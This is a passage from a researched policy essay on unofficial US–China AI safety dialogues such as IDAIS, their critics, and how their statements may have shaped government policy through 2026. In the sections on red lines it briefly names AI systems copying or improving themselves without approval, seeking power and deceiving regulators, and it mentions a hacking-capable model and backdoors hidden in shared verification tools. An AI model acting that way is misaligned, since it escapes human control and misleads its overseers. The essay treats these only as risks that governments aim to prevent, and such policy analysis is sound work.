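### Participants who are not free of the state

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, call hope of cooperation with the Chinese Communist Party on AI "a fool's errand" in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). Their main example is a 2006 agreement that put a reactor design by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear programme. Over the following decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical data, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. They are writing about cooperation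 between governments, but their argument also applies to unofficial talks if Chinese scientists cannot speak independently of their government.

Guest and colleagues partly accept this premise. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than the others, and say this may affect how the others interpret what they say. They would still invite them, and note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position. Those ties are also useful, because a scientist who has them is more likely to be able to tell someone in power what the foreigners said.

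Some also doubt that China's concern about safety is sincere. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests in *MAD problem* that it is performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". China Media Project wants outsiders to judge Chinese promises by observable safety failures, and says that well-connected groups such as Concordia AI amplify those promises. This criticism is relevant to IDAIS because Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks Beijing probably backed its AI safety institute mainly to take part in global discussions. Sheehan's method does not require sincerity because it relies on evidence of work already done. The IDAIS statements offer less protection against insincerity because they record opinions.

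Western participants run a different risk. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse these participants of improper dealings with an adversary, and that officials may resent what looks like unauthorised foreign policy. Either reaction would weaken the people most concerned about safety. One remedy they suggest is to invite people from other countries, as IDAIS does, so that the meeting looks less like a US–China affair.

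### Leaks of capability and intelligence

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn of two dangers. Participants might spread technical knowledge, which Guest had also warned about in an earlier paper. They might also reveal how advanced their country's systems are, which could show a rival where to invest or what to attack. They might do so deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while discussing which research areas are attracting money.

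Sharing AI safety techniques is risky because many of them have other uses. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to make a model follow whatever values they prefer. A test of a model's hacking ability could also help train that ability. Even a technique that only makes systems more reliable might encourage an army to use them more widely. American officials once refused to share nuclear-weapon locks with Pakistan partly for this reason, although they had shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

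The usual reply is to choose subjects carefully. Guest and Williams list many they consider low-risk, including red lines, lessons from regulation and possible routes to catastrophe. Most of the content of the IDAIS statements would fit on that list. The paper does not cover espionage against attendees, which no choice of agenda would prevent.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine technical work more closely. They ask whether cooperation in an area would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. Here is how they assess four areas:

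| Area | Main concern | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security; a partner might hide a backdoor in a joint tool and fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols | A government or company might shape standards to suit itself | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A partner might use shared computers or software to build dangerous systems | More challenging |
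| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities might help a rival improve its own | More challenging |

Protocols do well because they mostly codify what everyone already knows. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that someone is more likely to discover a backdoor.

These judgements complicate Carnegie's proposals, because Sheehan and Singer both want the two countries to exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, which falls in one of the more difficult areas. Both suggest restrictions that would make the exchange safer but less useful. Singer says that neither side should share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, and that the American government should consult AI companies about what is safe to say. Sheehan would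 move to broader approaches to testing if technical details proved too risky.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials also value talks for what Washington can learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to Americans who worry that talks leak information, but it gives Chinese officials reason to worry about leaks too.

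### Safety as a bargaining chip

The most formidable sceptic is Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to gain access to American technology, citing the Chinese delegation's complaints in Geneva about chips. He thinks China cares more about catching up than about terrorists using AI, and that it would regard any limit on its systems as arms control, which it has long distrusted. He adds that nobody could verify an agreement and that China would probably not keep one.

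McGuire puts the American lead at eight months. He would tighten export controls until it grew to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to fear American AI and might accept limits on both countries. In the meantime, he would allow a dialogue if it dealt only with safety.

Singer and Sheehan agree with McGuire about bargaining. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, and Sheehan says the United States should walk away if concessions are all that Chinese officials want. MacCarthy and Schonander respond to McGuire's wider argument by saying that he treats the dialogue as a negotiation. If neither side promises anything, there is nothing to verify. That reply applies to Sheehan's plan but not to the IDAIS proposals, which depend on verification. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a good subject for joint research, but describe methods for checking the use of computing power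 as "nascent".

Track two is somewhat protected from this kind of bargaining because scientists have no export controls to trade, but it could still make a trade between governments easier. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions just to get China to talk. Chinese participants, in turn, are suspicious of Washington. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who has taken part in unofficial AI talks, said in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* that China probably hopes Washington will distinguish AI governance from "technological containment". McGuire's policy would make that distinction harder to believe. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said at the Brookings event that each new round of sanctions had made the dialogue more difficult.

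McGuire also doubts the Pugwash precedent. He writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the test ban and the Washington–Moscow hotline followed within nine months. Pugwash had begun five years before the crisis. On this reading, fear made the governments act, and the scientists' earlier work mattered only once leaders wanted an agreement. China has had no comparable experience with AI. McGuire still concedes that talks could build relationships and lay a foundation for later negotiations, which is much of what Hass and Edelman claim for them.

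### Agreement among the like-minded

Even sincere agreement between experts may reveal little about their governments. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank that runs its own unofficial talks, told NPR that such talks can gain time and help prepare for official contact. But he said they need government support, and that when leadership is missing "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement.

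The Brookings talks are a useful check on how far the consensus at IDAIS extends, because they involved a different selection of Chinese experts and gave a different impression of Chinese opinion. Hass said in January 2025 that his Chinese colleagues had seemed more sceptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre agreed there was a gap and attributed it partly to a Chinese focus on practical applications. Four months earlier, the Chinese scientists at IDAIS-Venice had signed a warning about the loss of control of advanced AI. A track-two participant writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* was also struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". Shanahan has since found Chinese participants more convinced that the subject is too important not to discuss.

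Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 Chinese and American texts from governments and companies, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. Such texts are better evidence of official positions than a list of signatures. But the strong overlaps they highlight include transparency and reliability, which are more ordinary concerns than those of IDAIS. They did not formally measure whether different researchers would classify the texts the same way. They collected the documents in April 2024, before President Donald Trump rescinded the Biden order on AI that was an important part of the American material.

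### Overlaps between judges and judged

Many of the people who assess these dialogues also take part in them or work with those who do. Hass and Edelman are judging their own project. Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement, though Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy and Singer and Sheehan write in their own names. Singer also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, with Bengio, Siddiqui and SAIF's co-founder Conor McGurk. Singer and several other co-authors had posts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which later co-hosted IDAIS-London. The paper cites the Venice meeting as a source for the idea of cooperating on verification, so its favourable assessment of that idea is not independent support for the Venice proposal.

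The research on leaks comes from the same circle of people. Fynn Heide, SAIF's other co-founder, co-wrote Oliver Guest's earlier paper on dialogues, and staff at RAND and Guest's institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, helped write the Bucknall paper.

IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also share people and money. Xiao recalled that Brookings proposed the talks in 2019 to the chair of the Tsinghua centre, a former vice foreign minister. This description fits Fu Ying, who has signed three IDAIS statements. The Berggruen Institute, which co-organised IDAIS-Venice, helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

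Few people know both AI safety and Chinese policy well, so some overlap is unavoidable. This does not make their arguments wrong, but several favourable papers may reflect the views of one small network. McGuire has no such ties on record, but he is not neutral either. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he worked on chip controls for the Biden administration and now argues for making them stricter.

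## What can be traced from the statements to government policy

Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that many governments have drawn on the IDAIS statements would be easy to confirm if an official text cited a statement or copied wording too distinctive to have come from anywhere else. A documented briefing followed by a change of policy would also be good evidence, as would testimony from an official, like Sarah Beran's account of how unofficial talks helped restart contacts between the two militaries. Similar timing is weaker evidence, because scientists and officials react to the same events. A shared concern is also weak evidence, since a government can worry about losing control of AI without having got that worry from IDAIS.

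### Safety advocates in China

Some Chinese scientists were worrying about extreme risks years before the first IDAIS meeting. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, dates the early signs to about 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that an AI system able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. Gao was well placed to pass this warning to the Communist Party's most senior leaders, because he had led the Politburo's first study session on AI. Also in 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan called for AI to be "always under human control".

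President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained nearly the same words. The committee's document is a more likely source for them than IDAIS-Oxford, which took place that month. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that warns of extinction from AI, dates the initiative to 20 October, the last day of the Oxford meeting. CHAI published the Oxford statement eleven days later.

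Other IDAIS ideas also have more than one possible origin. The Oxford statement's demand that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety had appeared shortly before in a paper by Yao, Xue, Bengio, Hinton and others. A government that adopted the figure could have taken it from either text.

Sheehan treats the Oxford and Beijing meetings as part of a wider shift that also included the arrival of ChatGPT, a growing body of Chinese safety research and the Bletchley summit. But he describes a plausible route from such meetings to policy. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and often have more say than their American counterparts, so a warning signed by Yao carries weight.

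Four months after IDAIS-Beijing, the party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in its decision from the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. Only the timing connects the decision to IDAIS-Beijing. The clause is in a section on public safety, near food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats in mind. However, the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that concern IDAIS.

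In one case, Chinese policy advisers may have influenced an IDAIS statement. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a report, with Xue as its lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good and urged governments to fund and share tools for assessing risk. Two months later the Venice signatories built their statement around the same phrase and adopted the standard Chinese term for it. The Oxford signatories had used the phrase first in English, so Chinese advisers may have borrowed it from IDAIS. They may also have given IDAIS a version that officials in Beijing already found acceptable.

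The best evidence of a link concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They name Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng as notable in building it. All four had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was one of the launch event's two hosts and later a partner in IDAIS-Shanghai.

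The wording of the launch document supports the same conclusion. The Venice signatories had asked for further "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. Five months later, CnAISDA proposed to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also includes the word "further", but it mentions early warning without thresholds. The part of the document that Singer and colleagues reproduce refers to "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" but does not name IDAIS.

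Two such close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they do not prove that the Chinese government adopted the Venice proposals. Although Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, its exact relationship to the state is unclear. The people behind it may simply have reused language they had already signed. If so, IDAIS supplied ideas, through its own participants, to a body that speaks for China abroad.

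Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's international origins to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes and gave Chinese experts a model to match. In June 2024 Chinese panellists at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role. Beijing's wish to join global discussions probably also played a large part. Singer and colleagues do not present IDAIS as the reason CnAISDA exists. Singer and Guest have each written papers with a co-founder of SAIF, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a larger role for IDAIS.

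The association, CnAISDA, has not gained much power in China either. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA also showed few signs of testing Chinese models. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Its supporters do not always agree with IDAIS's positions. Fu used the newspaper article that introduced the association to defend open-source models against Bengio's warnings about them.

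China's leaders spoke more concretely about the dangers soon after the launch. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary included a call for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. The summary also resembles the Venice proposal on emergency preparedness, but the Third Plenum had placed AI safety alongside emergency response two months before the Venice meeting.

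The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are a clearer case of an international text shaping Chinese practice than the IDAIS statements. In Seoul, leading developers promised to set risk thresholds for their models. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later issued a domestic version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu AI was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. IDAIS may have influenced the company, or the chief executive may already have favoured both.

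### The ban on unapproved self-replication

The ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval and help is the easiest of the five Beijing red lines to trace to government policy, because it is the most distinctive.

The Beijing statement's ban on AI systems copying themselves reappeared in March 2025 in *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article on limits for AI behaviour. The first item on its list reads: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." The article names the Beijing statement and says that IDAIS had explored a similar concept. But it omits the Beijing lines on self-improvement, power seeking and deceiving regulators, and it stresses that listing a red line is not a call for regulators to impose it. Stuart Russell, an IDAIS founder, was a contributor, so the article does not show that the idea had gained new supporters.

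The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched at the United Nations in September 2025, reached many more people. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. Its examples include a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this example to senior Chinese and American scientists, and elsewhere they cite the Beijing statement by name.

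The *Global Call* is looser than the Beijing text. Under the Beijing text, a system needs human assistance as well as approval, so a company could not let its AI develop a successor alone, whereas the *Global Call* wording would allow this with permission. The *Global Call*'s organisers add that they do not endorse any particular red line, and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

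All four IDAIS founders signed the call, as did Hinton, Xue and Zeng. Many other signatories had no known part in IDAIS, including some legislators. Among these were Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, two members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU AI Act, and Scott Wiener, a state senator who wrote California's AI safety legislation. Their signatures are the closest known link between the red line and Western legislators. By mid-2026 the organisers had reported workshops with representatives of the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and other governments, but these had produced no intergovernmental agreement.

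The organisers also list official texts that they regard as precedents. They cite the EU AI Act for its ban on applications that pose an "unacceptable risk", and the American government's AI Action Plan for its support for better testing, on which governments could later base thresholds. They do not credit either measure to IDAIS or present either as a source for the ban on self-replication. The World Economic Forum article helps to explain the gap between these measures and that ban by distinguishing limits on how people use AI, such as the EU Act's restrictions on video surveillance, from limits on what an AI system may do by itself.

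Official Chinese statements support human control of AI in general, but none of the ones that MIRI quotes mentions self-replication. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford signatories asked for the means to shut systems down, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". However, MIRI was collecting speeches and declarations, and a rule on self-replication would be more likely to appear in a technical standard.

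The conference's closing text is a fairer test, because it lists priorities at length and IDAIS had met beside the same conference a year earlier. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the text in full. The statement says that AI must remain under human control and that AI agents need "behavioral boundaries", tracing and risk alerts. It warns of threats to power, finance and transport, and of misuse by terrorists and criminals. These points are compatible with the IDAIS statements, and the section on infrastructure resembles the London statement. But the text sets no red lines and does not mention self-replication or IDAIS. The passage on terrorists and criminals closely follows the CnAISDA launch document, which is more than a year older than the London statement.

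The phrase "red lines" alone is weak evidence of the statements' influence. Concordia AI's newsletter reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both called for red lines between China and the United States in May 2026. They meant limits on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, a subject that is not on the Beijing list.

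### The official dialogue of 2026

IDAIS-London ended on 19 April 2026, and President Donald Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. During the visit, he and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May.

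Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks and would need a month to decide which ministries to send. The officials who met in New York on 20 September had mainly economic responsibilities. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) names Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng on the Chinese side. They discussed tariffs as well as AI. The Americans proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), export controls on chips, a source of friction at the 2024 Geneva meeting, were not on the agenda.

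Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The American announcement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese government promised one "in November". Neither announcement limits what developers may build or release. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

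On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs unofficial talks of its own. He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the November round was still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

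Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes a further agreement on safety, but one of the governments needs to confirm it before it can count as a result.

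The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had argued that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. That describes the September result well. The London signatories had also wanted governments to build their own capacity to evaluate models.

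The dialogue resembles the London statement in its focus on non-state actors, its interest in testing before release and the special role it gives the United States and China. But Bessent's remarks included the focus on non-state actors by 14 May, and the earliest known publication of the London text is from 27 May. A participant could have briefed officials privately before publication, though nobody has said that this happened. Prominent Chinese figures were also asking for talks before the London meeting. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Fu is an IDAIS signatory, but she has many other reasons to hold that view and other ways to promote it.

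A closer match comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. On 12 May Xiao Qian, one of its Chinese participants, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to Concordia AI's newsletter. Both ideas later appeared in the official dialogue. But Cai suggested much the same two days after Xiao, and the Americans formally proposed the incident channel in September. The idea was circulating too widely to be attributed to one set of unofficial talks.

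Events could also have moved the governments without help from scientists. In Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Bessent describes Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, as a sudden jump in ability and predicts similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He then discusses the talks with China and the need to keep such models from non-state actors. On the Chinese side, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos on 13 May as evidence that managing AI risks had become a global problem.

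This explanation fits the record better than one based on IDAIS, because an official and an influential institute both mentioned Mythos, and neither is known to have mentioned the London meeting. It also explains why the statement resembles the dialogue, since the London signatories were responding to the same growth in hacking ability. But it is also unproven. Bessent spoke of Mythos and the talks together without saying that one had caused the other. Both presidents also had reason to want results from a summit, and Bessent listed the talks on AI, trade and investment as its three main achievements.

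The Chinese institute's essay has one link to IDAIS's founders, which is its reliance on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads that report, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have served as senior advisers on it. The British government commissioned the report, which is separate from IDAIS.
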